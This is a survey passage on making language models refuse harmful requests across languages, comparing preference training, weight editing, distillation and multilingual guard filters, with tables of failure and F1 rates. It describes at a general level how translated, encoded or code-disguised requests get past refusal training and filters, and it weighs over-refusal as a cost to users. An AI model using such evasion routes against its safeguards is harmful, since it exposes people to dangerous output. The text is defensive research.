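### Preference data from native speakers and from many languages

*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) summarises related experiments run in 2024 by researchers at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha and co-authors paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts. The researchers used these prompts to compare supervised fine-tuning with DPO. Both methods significantly reduced harmful answers across languages without reducing general performance. Five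 of the summary's six authors also worked on that study, so they were assessing their own work.

For *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang and co-authors translated English prompts into 22 languages and collected answers from several models that differed in multilingual ability. Preference training on more languages improved overall performance. The study was about the general quality of answers, so it supports preference training in many languages but doesn't show that this also improves refusal.

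### Why training against toxic text carries over

Training a model in English to avoid toxic text seems to transfer well to other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models the beginnings of sentences in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, perhaps because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

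To find out why, they examined mGPT's neurons. Part of each layer computes a sum over its neurons,

output = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

where aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds to the text so far, and vⱼ is a fixed vector that makes certain next words more likely. Some of these vectors promoted sexual or insulting words in several languages at once. Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that both promoted toxic words and were active on toxic prompts. Turning those 36 down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO had a similar effect on the same neurons, reducing their activity in every language.

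Refusal can't work this way. A model can avoid toxic text by avoiding recognisable words, without judging what the user wants, but instructions for committing fraud may consist entirely of polite, ordinary words. To refuse well, a model must recognise the purpose of a request, decline harmful requests in the user's language, and still answer harmless ones. This fits Kompella and Mahajan's finding that Sarvam-30B shared a harm signal across languages but turned it into refusal less reliably in Indian languages.

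This explanation is plausible but unproven. The 2025 review by Yong and colleagues lists the contrast between toxicity and refusal as an open question. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because the two kinds of study used different languages. Li and colleagues tested toxicity only in languages with a good or moderate supply of text, and refusal trained in English carried over fairly well to the European languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested. Even for toxicity, transfer was weaker in languages that mGPT represented less like English, such as Hindi and Korean. The reduction in toxicity had a correlation of 0.73 with how well the model could match translated sentences in two languages. A fair comparison would train one model on both tasks in English and test it on both in Hausa.

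The toxicity training also made the text less fluent by an automatic measure, and several of the larger models gave less varied continuations. Li and colleagues ran general tests on one model in four languages, and its scores hardly changed.

### Reward-gap optimisation

Translated preference data is often faulty, and DPO takes each pair at face value. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead used the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. Their method relies on a quantity they call the reward gap. For a harmful request x with a safe and an unsafe answer,

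RG = S(x, safe answer) − S(x, unsafe answer)

where S is the average log-probability per token, the same score that Shah and colleagues used to measure sycophancy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English. Since e^1.58 ≈ 4.9, a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the model barely favoured the safe answer. Attacks on the same requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

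MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, tries to give each language the English gap:

1. Translate an English request and its two answers into the target language.
2. Compute the English gap with the original model, and keep it fixed as the target.
3. Compute the gap for the translated version with the model in training, and adjust the weights to bring it closer to the English one.
4. Penalise changes to the model's internal representation of the English request, so that English ability is not lost.

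The loss is the average, over all the training examples, of

(β · RG_target language − RG_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

where β is a scaling constant, h is the representation of the English request in the model being trained, and h₀ is the same representation in the original model. With β = 1, an English gap of 1.6 and a Swahili gap of 0.1, the first term is (0.1 − 1.6)² = 2.25. It falls to zero once the Swahili gap reaches 1.6. The DPO loss, by contrast, always falls a little further if the model widens the gap, even when a bad translation has made the "safe" answer meaningless.

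Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 English pairs, which they machine-translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives Llama's results on the MultiJail requests. Every answer except a meaningful refusal counts as a failure, so irrelevant answers raise the failure rates. ORPO and CPO are other ways of training on preference pairs.

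| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| ORPO | 9.5% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 1.3% | 18.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| CPO | 22.9% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 44.2% |
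| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

These results partly contradict Shen and colleagues. Added data can make a model much safer in a low-resource language, at least if the model is already reasonably good at that language. Llama 3.1 is probably better at Bengali than Llama 2 was at Igbo. But the results also support Shen and colleagues' finding that low-resource languages benefit less. DPO cut Arabic failures by 85% but left Swahili failures almost unchanged on this test. On another set of requests, it reduced Swahili failures from 49% to 18%.

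The training method mattered at least as much as the data. All the methods in the table used the same 700 pairs, but the average failure rate after training ranged from 6% to 44%, and CPO made the model less safe. When Zhao and colleagues ran MPO with the Bengali gap instead of the English one as the standard for every language, the average failure rate rose to 58%. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns for every method, and some of the alternatives to MPO got worse.

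Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, improved less. Its average failure rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%, and in Bengali MPO lowered the rate only from 20.3% to 16.5%.

MPO did little harm to general ability. Llama's average score on a knowledge test in the six target languages fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, while its score on mathematics problems rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. Removing the penalty on English representations made the model slightly safer but lowered its conversation score from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. Failures in English also fell, from 14.6% to 2.2%, so MPO made the model more likely to refuse in general as well as improving transfer. As in the European experiment, mathematics and general knowledge questions would not show whether the model had also become too cautious. Testing for that requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as harmless questions about drugs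 or crime.

### Consistency losses and edited weights

MPO still needs safe and unsafe answers in the target language, though these can be machine-translated. A 2026 method by Bu and co-authors, described in a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, needs no example answers in the target languages. It adds a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary training, which increases as the internal representations of different language versions of the same text point in more different directions. A single update can therefore improve alignment in several languages at once. If the model processes a Swahili request internally as it does the English version, English safety training should apply to both.

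According to the review, the method improved generalisation across languages and tasks, and its main advantage is that it needs little supervision. In principle, it should also carry over how the model handles harmless requests in English, so over-refusal in Swahili would come to resemble over-refusal in English. However, the method can't supply what the English training lacks. For example, a Hausa insult with no English counterpart has no English representation to match.

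*Sparse weight editing* goes further and does without a training run. Its developers, Liang and co-authors, found that a model's safety behaviour depends heavily on a small subset of its weights. As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Find the safety-related weights, using a high-resource language in which the model refuses reliably.
2. Calculate a linear transformation that moves the representations of harmful low-resource requests into the region where those weights take effect. A formula gives the answer directly, as it does for a line of best fit.
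3. Apply the transformation by editing the weights.

Liang and co-authors tested it in eight languages on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Attacks in low-resource languages succeeded less often, and scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods such as MPO, which use signals from high-resource languages to supervise training.

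Other researchers edit larger components. Soteria, a 2025 method by Banerjee and co-authors, adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for harmful output in each language. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Shin and Hwang (2026) copy whole layers from a safety-trained model into one specialised in a low-resource language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that both methods improved safety and preserved language quality or general test scores.

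A change that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful Swahili requests might have the same effect on harmless ones, and reasoning tests can't detect that side effect. AdaSteer, one of the activation methods that Aziz and colleagues tested, had it.

### Copying refusals from another model

Developers can also have a well-aligned "teacher" model write refusals and train a weaker "student" on them, a technique called distillation. Distillation replaces human-written answers, which are slow and expensive to collect in many languages. Cohere's researchers had a teacher model generate refusals to published harmful prompts, automatically translated the data to cover 101 languages, and fine-tuned Aya 101 on the result. According to Peppin and colleagues, human experts judged that harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78% to 89%. However, the general quality of Aya's answers declined.

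Distillation can make models less safe if the teacher's answers are unclear. In a 2026 experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, Zhang and co-authors distilled refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini into open multilingual models. Without filtering, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. The researchers blamed "boundary" refusals, which neither clearly refused nor clearly helped and which confused the student models. Filtering these out reduced the damage. The unfiltered set was larger but did worse, which is further evidence against measuring coverage by the number of training examples.

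A model can also act as its own teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four languages and tested on ten. It reports that safety also improved in the six languages left out of training and that the model kept its knowledge and reasoning ability. Other training methods still left the model inadequately safe in Swahili and Javanese.

Training a model in a new language without attention to safety can weaken its existing safeguards. Upadhayay and Behzadan found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on entirely harmless data in new languages.

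### Translated and native preference data

Translation is the cheapest way to extend a safety dataset, and it may be good enough for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as bomb-making. MPO worked with three translation models of different quality, while the results of the other training methods varied much more with translation quality. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Hindi by Paul and co-authors, who used a very large language model to translate because ordinary translation software corrupted code, formulas and web links. Training on 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

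No filter can add harms that are missing from the English data. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", used in South-East Asia to insult people of Asian descent for supposedly adopting Western values.

Native speakers can supply such examples, but this costs much more per language. For the Aya prompts, paid annotators wrote each prompt, translated it into English, classified the harm, and marked it as "global", meaning recognised as harmful almost anywhere, or "local", meaning tied to a particular culture or history. That dataset covers eight languages, while automatic translation extended the Aya refusals to 101. Peppin and colleagues report that training on local harms also made models safer on global ones. If this holds more widely, native data is useful for more than covering local harms.

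Preference pairs add work because someone has to provide both a good and a bad answer to each prompt. In 2025, Lim and co-authors used a method that doesn't require pairs for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this method, combined with supervised fine-tuning, reduced toxicity by 99%. As with the toxicity results for English training, this doesn't show that refusal would improve as much.

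Templates are a compromise between translating prompts and writing them in the new language. Neuwinger and colleagues remove the words that make an English prompt harmful, translate the remaining frame, and fill the gaps with terms in the new language. Because the text it receives is harmless, the translating model rarely refuses. For some prompts, they fill the gaps with local groups, events or organisations from a machine-written profile of the culture. These localised prompts take more resources to produce, and many local references don't fit a given template. Localised prompts number about 97,000 in a training collection of 1.8 million.

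Filling the same frames with harmless words gives the model pairs of prompts that look alike but call for different answers, which refusal-only datasets lack. Some of the harmless prompts call for a full answer, and others for a useful answer that leaves out dangerous details. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on the collection made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests. However, experts disputed many of the "benign" labels, and training a model to answer harmful prompts mislabeled as benign could undo some of the safety gain.

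### Inferring the cause from the repair

In many of these experiments, the added training was enough to reduce failures, as the coverage explanation predicts. But this doesn't prove that a lack of training in those languages caused the failures, because a model can become safer in Bengali for reasons unrelated to Bengali data. For example, training on refusals in any language may make a model more likely to refuse in all of them. Editing weights or recalibrating activations can also reduce failures with little or no training in the affected language, which suggests that some models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

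To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need to compare added Bengali data with the same amount of added English data. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their 8B model, training separate copies on 2,889 pairs in one language each. Training on Latvian lowered the unsafe-response rate in Latvian to 8.1%, but training on English lowered it to 6.2%. English training gave a lower rate than training in the language itself for seven of the 11 other languages. Latvian training, however, left the rate in English at 35%.

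These comparisons count against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which a model needs safety examples in each language to refuse harmful requests in that language. They count less against a version that also requires the refusal to be in the user's language, because English training often made the 8B model switch languages. The results might also differ for a model that had never had safety training, or for languages further from English. The 70B model did benefit from more languages in the smaller-language tests, although adding languages also added data.

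Failed repairs are just as hard to interpret. When Shen and colleagues' Hausa data helped little, the cause could have been limited pretraining in Hausa, poor translation or an uninformative reward model. In the MPO study, the same 700 pairs gave widely different results depending on the method, so a poor method could easily make useful data seem ineffective.

A stronger test would hold the number of examples fixed, vary their language, and include harmless requests and a comprehension check in each language. Developers of frontier models could run it on a far larger scale than academics, but they disclose little about their multilingual safety training. In 2025, Yong and colleagues examined 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

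## Filters in many languages, and how they compare with training

A developer whose model answers harmful requests in Hausa can leave the model as it is and put a filter around it. The filter can be much smaller than the model, and the developer can replace it at any time. But the filter may also work poorly in Hausa.

Most tests of filters report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean:

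F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Guard models that work mainly in English

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested its own guard model and several earlier ones on MultiJail, the benchmark of plain harmful requests in ten languages. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Guard model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2% | 38.5% |
| DuoGuard | 89.2% | 41.8% |
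| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.6% | 66.9% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4% | 73.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 93.9% | 86.4% |

These requests have no adversarial wording, so the drops suggest structural gaps in the filters. MD-Judge and DuoGuard beat Llama Guard 3 in English but lose more than half their score in other languages. If a developer put either of them in front of a model that refuses reliably only in English, a translated request could easily get past both the filter and the model.

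A guard's list of supported languages is a poor guide to these results. DuoGuard officially covers 29 languages, but according to Kumar and colleagues, its developers tested it in only four, all with very large resources. Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), and these include only two of MultiJail's nine non-English languages, yet Llama Guard 3 lost less than two points.

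Llama Guard did worse on another set of languages. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) found that it blocked 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% in nine Southeast Asian languages, while OpenAI's moderation service fell from 60% to 29%. For jailbreak prompts in the Southeast Asian languages, Llama Guard blocked 41% and OpenAI's service 22%. The paper seems to compare these rates with the English rates for plain prompts, so the drops reflect the jailbreak wording as well as the language.

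### One guard model for many languages

PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, each pairing a request with a model's answer. About 1.47 million are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real chatbot conversations. Kumar and colleagues had other models label the English examples and copied the labels to the translations. They then trained general-purpose language models on this data to produce PolyGuard, which labels both the request and the answer as harmful or not and reports whether the answer is a refusal.

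Speakers of each language rated a sample of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. Translating a text from English rarely changed their majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Individual raters agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how closely any filter can match such labels.

Kumar and colleagues also trained separate versions of PolyGuard only on translations or only on real conversations. On PolyGuard's own test, the 7-billion-parameter version trained on translations scored 85%, and the one trained on real conversations scored 65%. But that test consists of translations from the same English dataset as the translated training data. On a group of outside multilingual benchmarks, the two versions tied at about 75%, although the one trained on real conversations had less than a third as much data. A translated test can therefore make translated training data look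 better than it is.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started with XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and proceeded as follows:

1. Translate the MultiJail requests into all 100 languages, run them through XLM-R and average its internal representations, which gives one point per language.
2. Group nearby points into eight clusters.
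3. Pick one or two better-resourced languages from each cluster.
4. Translate an English safety dataset of 30,000 examples into these languages and train XLM-R on it to label text as safe or unsafe.

The larger version of CREST, with about half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3% on six English test sets. On translations of those sets into 11 languages left out of its training, its average F1 ranged from 82.6% in Icelandic to 86.3% in Javanese, with Hausa at 83.9%.

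The clusters explain only part of this transfer. Bansal and Mishra's model averaged 86.3% across six languages in the Indian cluster when trained on Hindi alone, and 82.7% when trained on Chinese alone. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, Chinese training led Hindi training by less than a point. Most of the benefit seems to come from XLM-R, regardless of the training language. Training in the target language wasn't always better, either. In Sindhi, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.1%, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6%. Similarly, English refusal training sometimes beat training in a smaller European language.

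These scores are a poor measure of false alarms. Some of the six sets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. The larger CREST scored 93% on MultiJail but 70% on XSTest, which is designed to expose exaggerated caution. The non-English versions of all six sets are also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of naturally collected material, the larger CREST scored only 57%, while the smaller version scored 69%.

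Other developers have tried to reduce the data guards need by training them to reason before they give a label. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two such guards from 2025. MrGuard improved average F1 by more than 15% across eight languages, and ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

### Translating into English before classifying

A developer can also machine-translate each text into English and run an English filter on the translation, which avoids collecting labelled data in every language. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025) tested this approach in 17 languages, mostly on comments and social media posts. The task was to detect toxic text such as insults and hate speech, so the results may not fully apply to harmful requests, which can be polite.

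They compared the best translation pipeline in each language with the best classifier that read the original text but had not been trained on that kind of data. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. It did better in 12 when both approaches used the same classifier, so the result does not depend on having more combinations to choose from.

Four of translation's 13 wins are in languages where both approaches did worse than guessing. Bell and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each approach separated toxic from harmless texts, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. In six languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), even the best translation pipeline scored below 0.5. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset of Indian-language comments, so that dataset's labels, or its kind of text, may be part of the problem. In the other ten languages, both approaches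 did better than guessing, and translation won in nine. In Ukrainian, for instance, translation raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85.

When Bell and colleagues had a classifier trained on the same kind of data as the test, translation outperformed it in only three of seven languages. Translation also helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, so it could raise protection overall while widening the gap between languages such as French and Kannada.

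The translator can also introduce errors. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the toxic texts because it has had safety training. Fine-tuning it on translation made these refusals rarer in every language, but detection improved mainly in the high-resource ones. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), translation is especially likely to change the meaning of text that is in dialect or mixes languages, and it can add toxic content as well as hide it.

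### Reading the main model's activations

Instead of running a second language model, a filter can use activations that the main model computes anyway. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for a layer where the same sentence has a similar activation in every language. They scored each layer by

U = average similarity of an English sentence and its translation − average similarity of an English sentence and an unrelated sentence in the other language

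Similarity here is the cosine between the two activations. A high U means the layer represents a sentence's meaning more than its language. In Llama 3.3 70B, U peaked in the middle layers, and Verma and colleagues chose the 57th of 81. They trained a small neural network to classify a request as harmful or harmless from its average activation at that layer.

OMNIGuard's training data came from 2,800 English examples translated into 52 other languages and 20 artificial encodings, such as base64. Including English, that made 73 languages and encodings. OMNIGuard was trained on half of them, and the rest were kept for testing. Its average accuracy was 86% across all the natural languages and 73% across the encodings. On the languages and encodings left out of training, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same training languages.

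OMNIGuard's advantage may partly come from flagging text more readily. Its largest leads were on test sets with almost no harmless texts, where false alarms could hardly lower its score. On three sets that mix toxic and non-toxic text, the original PolyGuard scored one to three points higher than OMNIGuard. About half the texts in those three sets must be harmless, because a guard that flagged almost nothing scored about 50% on them, but close to 0% on MultiJail and XSafety.

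PolyGuard's scores on XSafety depend heavily on how the items are labeled. Verma and colleagues counted nearly all the items as harmful and report that PolyGuard classified 96% of them correctly. Kumar and colleagues labeled the items automatically and found an F1 of about 35% outside English. XSafety contains many ordinary requests and remarks, and the first study probably counted flags on these as correct while the second counted them as false alarms.

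OMNIGuard is very fast because it reuses processing that the main model has to do anyway. It classified one set of test requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 for DuoGuard and 410 for PolyGuard. It also adapts quickly to new kinds of requests. When Verma and colleagues disguised harmful requests as computer code, a version trained only on English was right about half the time, but fewer than five examples of each disguise brought its accuracy close to 100%.

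The design needs access to activations, so outsiders cannot build it for a closed model. It also works less well in languages that the main model understands poorly. Harmful requests tend to score lower in low-resource languages, as the previous studies of activations found, so a threshold set in English may be too high for Amharic. Correcting this can take very little data. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each class in the new language often improved their simpler classifier. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language helped about as much in the others, but in Llama they transferred less well.

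Anthropic has combined separate filters with activation readings for its closed models. It trained its Constitutional Classifiers, announced in 2025, on synthetic examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and varied the examples in several ways, including by translating them into other languages. A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds simple classifiers that read the main model's activations, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more compute. Neither the translation nor the activation readings ensure equal protection in Hausa, because translation only carries over harms that are on the list and the activation readings may need a different threshold. Anthropic ran its September 2026 safety tests without its filters, so the tests don't show whether the filters protect equally well in Hausa.

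### Regional filters and translated training data

Some developers have built filters for a single region. For SEALGuard, Shan and Yang started from SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. This raised the model's F1 score from 26% to 98%, and the resulting filter blocked 97% of harmful prompts. SeaLLM's low initial score suggests that knowing the languages was not enough to make it a good filter. However, Shan and Yang trained and tested the filter on prompts from their own collection of 266,000, and a filter usually does better on prompts that resemble its training data.

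Singapore's government technology agency built a much smaller filter, described in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The agency trained it on about 26,000 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. Many are in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. An OpenAI model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses those numbers to label the text.

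Local data made the largest difference. The filter averaged an F1 of 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding the translations lowered the scores, so they left them out. They suspect the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong.

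LionGuard 2 worked well in Chinese and Malay, although its training set contained almost no text wholly in either language. It did worse in Tamil, scoring 67% on a Singaporean benchmark, compared with 88% in Singlish. Llama Guard 4 and a Google filter both scored 73% in Tamil, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 7%.

For CultureGuard, Joshi and co-authors generated safety examples in the target languages with a language model, filtered them automatically and had native speakers check them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a guard trained on the resulting 386,000 examples in nine languages did better on non-English tests than one trained on translated English data. The guard also worked in languages outside the nine.

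Translated data is clearly useful, since PolyGuard, CREST and OMNIGuard all depend on it. But their non-English tests are also mostly translations, so the tests rarely check for local harms. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard for eight languages used in Southeast Asia, gives an example. A leading guard let through a prompt that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim, and the model then gave a harmful answer.

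### Most flagged requests may be harmless

Benchmarks usually contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does, so a filter with a good score can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 70 |
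| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,069 |

Only 70 of the 1,069 flagged requests (about 6.5%) are harmful. If the filter blocks everything it flags, it blocks about 14 harmless requests for each harmful one.

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 98.6% of this filter's flags would be correct, and its F1 would be about 82%. In the traffic above, its F1 would be 12%, only because a smaller proportion of the requests are harmful.

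False alarms therefore matter greatly in languages where the filter is less accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests in Hausa, 100,000 requests would produce 4,995 false alarms, and only 1.4% of all flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 41%, more than any improvement in detection could achieve. Even if a filter caught every harmful request, only about 9% of its flags would be correct if it still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

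The same arithmetic applies to refusals that a model learns in training, but a developer has more options with a filter. The developer can send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate classifier, as Anthropic's 2026 system does, or set a different threshold for each language. To set a threshold well, the developer needs harmless requests in that language, written the way its speakers write.

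### Filters and training compared

Studies of filters mostly score labels on requests, while training experiments score a model's answers. MultiJail allows a rough comparison because researchers have used it for both. On this benchmark, MPO, the reward-gap training method, cut Llama 3.1 8B's average failure rate to 6%, and OMNIGuard misclassified about 6% of the requests. But the two results cover different models and languages. OMNIGuard's figure is also not a rate of harmful answers, because the main model may refuse requests that the filter misses. To compare the remedies properly, researchers would have to test one model on the same set of harmful and harmless requests with neither remedy, with each alone and with both.

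Filters and refusal training can both carry over to languages missing from the training data. The filters CREST and OMNIGuard worked in such languages, and English refusal training removed most unsafe answers in several smaller European languages. A filter's task is easier because it only has to produce a label, while a trained model has to refuse in the user's language.

Filters are much quicker to update than the main model. LionGuard 2 takes under two minutes to retrain on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on an early set of Singlish data, which took 16 hours on a specialised chip. It scored about the same as LionGuard 2 on their own test, but better on a separate benchmark. To change the main model, a developer has to train it again and check that it hasn't lost abilities or become less safe elsewhere, so a filter is the practical first response to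 a new jailbreak.

Even after a quick update, a filter given only English examples of the jailbreak may still miss it in other languages. A filter on the model's answers gives some protection, because a harmful answer may be easy to recognise even if the request was heavily disguised. But an attacker can try to get round this filter by asking for the answer in a language it handles badly.

A filter for a new language usually takes fewer resources to build than safety training, because it needs labelled texts instead of preference pairs. But it adds computation to every request unless it reads activations that the main model has already computed, while trained refusals add almost none. Shan and Yang also favour filters because safety fine-tuning can make a model less capable, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged.

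A filter doesn't change the model, but it still makes the model less useful if it blocks harmless requests. Filters usually allow or block a whole text, while a well-trained model can leave out only the harmful part. When a user asks about suicide, for example, the model can withhold details of methods and still offer support. Training can therefore preserve more of the useful content when the harm depends on what the answer includes.

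The case for training is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without a filter, and a small company that builds a Yoruba chatbot on it may never add one. Refusals that the model has learned are stored in its weights, so they come with the download. Someone can remove them, but only deliberately, whereas a filter can be missing because nobody installed it. This is a problem for OMNIGuard, because outsiders can build it only for open-weight models, and users of those models can leave it out.

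### When training and a filter miss the same requests

A developer of a hosted service can use both remedies, and each may catch what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same requests:

P(both miss) = P(training misses) × P(filter misses, given that training misses)

Suppose that in language L, training fails to prevent a harmful answer to 40% of harmful requests, and a filter on its own would miss 30%. If the failures are independent, the filter also misses 30% of the requests that training misses, and the combined miss rate is

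0.40 × 0.30 = 12%

At worst, every request that the filter misses is also one that training misses. The filter then misses 75% of training's failures, and the combined rate is

0.40 × 0.75 = 30%

Adding training in L to the filter would not have prevented any more harmful answers, but it would still protect people who use the model without the filter.

Safety training and filters are likely to fail on the same requests because they often depend on similar data. If both use translated English examples, an insult that exists only in L will be missing from both. The main model and the guard may also have the same gaps in pretraining, especially if one company built both from the same base model. For example, suppose 80% of the harmful requests in L involve harms that the English data covers, 20% involve local ones, and the model and the guard fail independently within each group.

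| Type of harm | Share of requests | Training misses | Filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by English data | 80% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Local | 20% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 30% | 16% |

Training and the filter each miss the same share of requests overall as before, but together they miss 16% instead of 12%. More than half of the requests about local harms get past both, which the combined average doesn't show.

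A developer can reduce the overlap by building the second layer from different material. A filter trained on native text from L could catch local insults missing from the translated refusal training, and a filter on answers uses evidence that wasn't available when the request arrived. A classifier that reads the main model's activations will probably fail when those activations don't capture the request's meaning, but it could catch requests that the model represents as harmful and answers anyway.

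Using training and a filter together can also increase false alarms. If training makes the model refuse 1% of harmless requests in language L and the filter blocks 1%, between 1% and 2% of harmless requests go unanswered, depending on how many are rejected by both.

A developer can't tell from separate miss rates how often training and the filter fail on the same requests, but can measure this by running the filter on the requests that the trained model answered unsafely. In the example with local harms, the filter would miss 40% of those requests, compared with 30% of all harmful requests.
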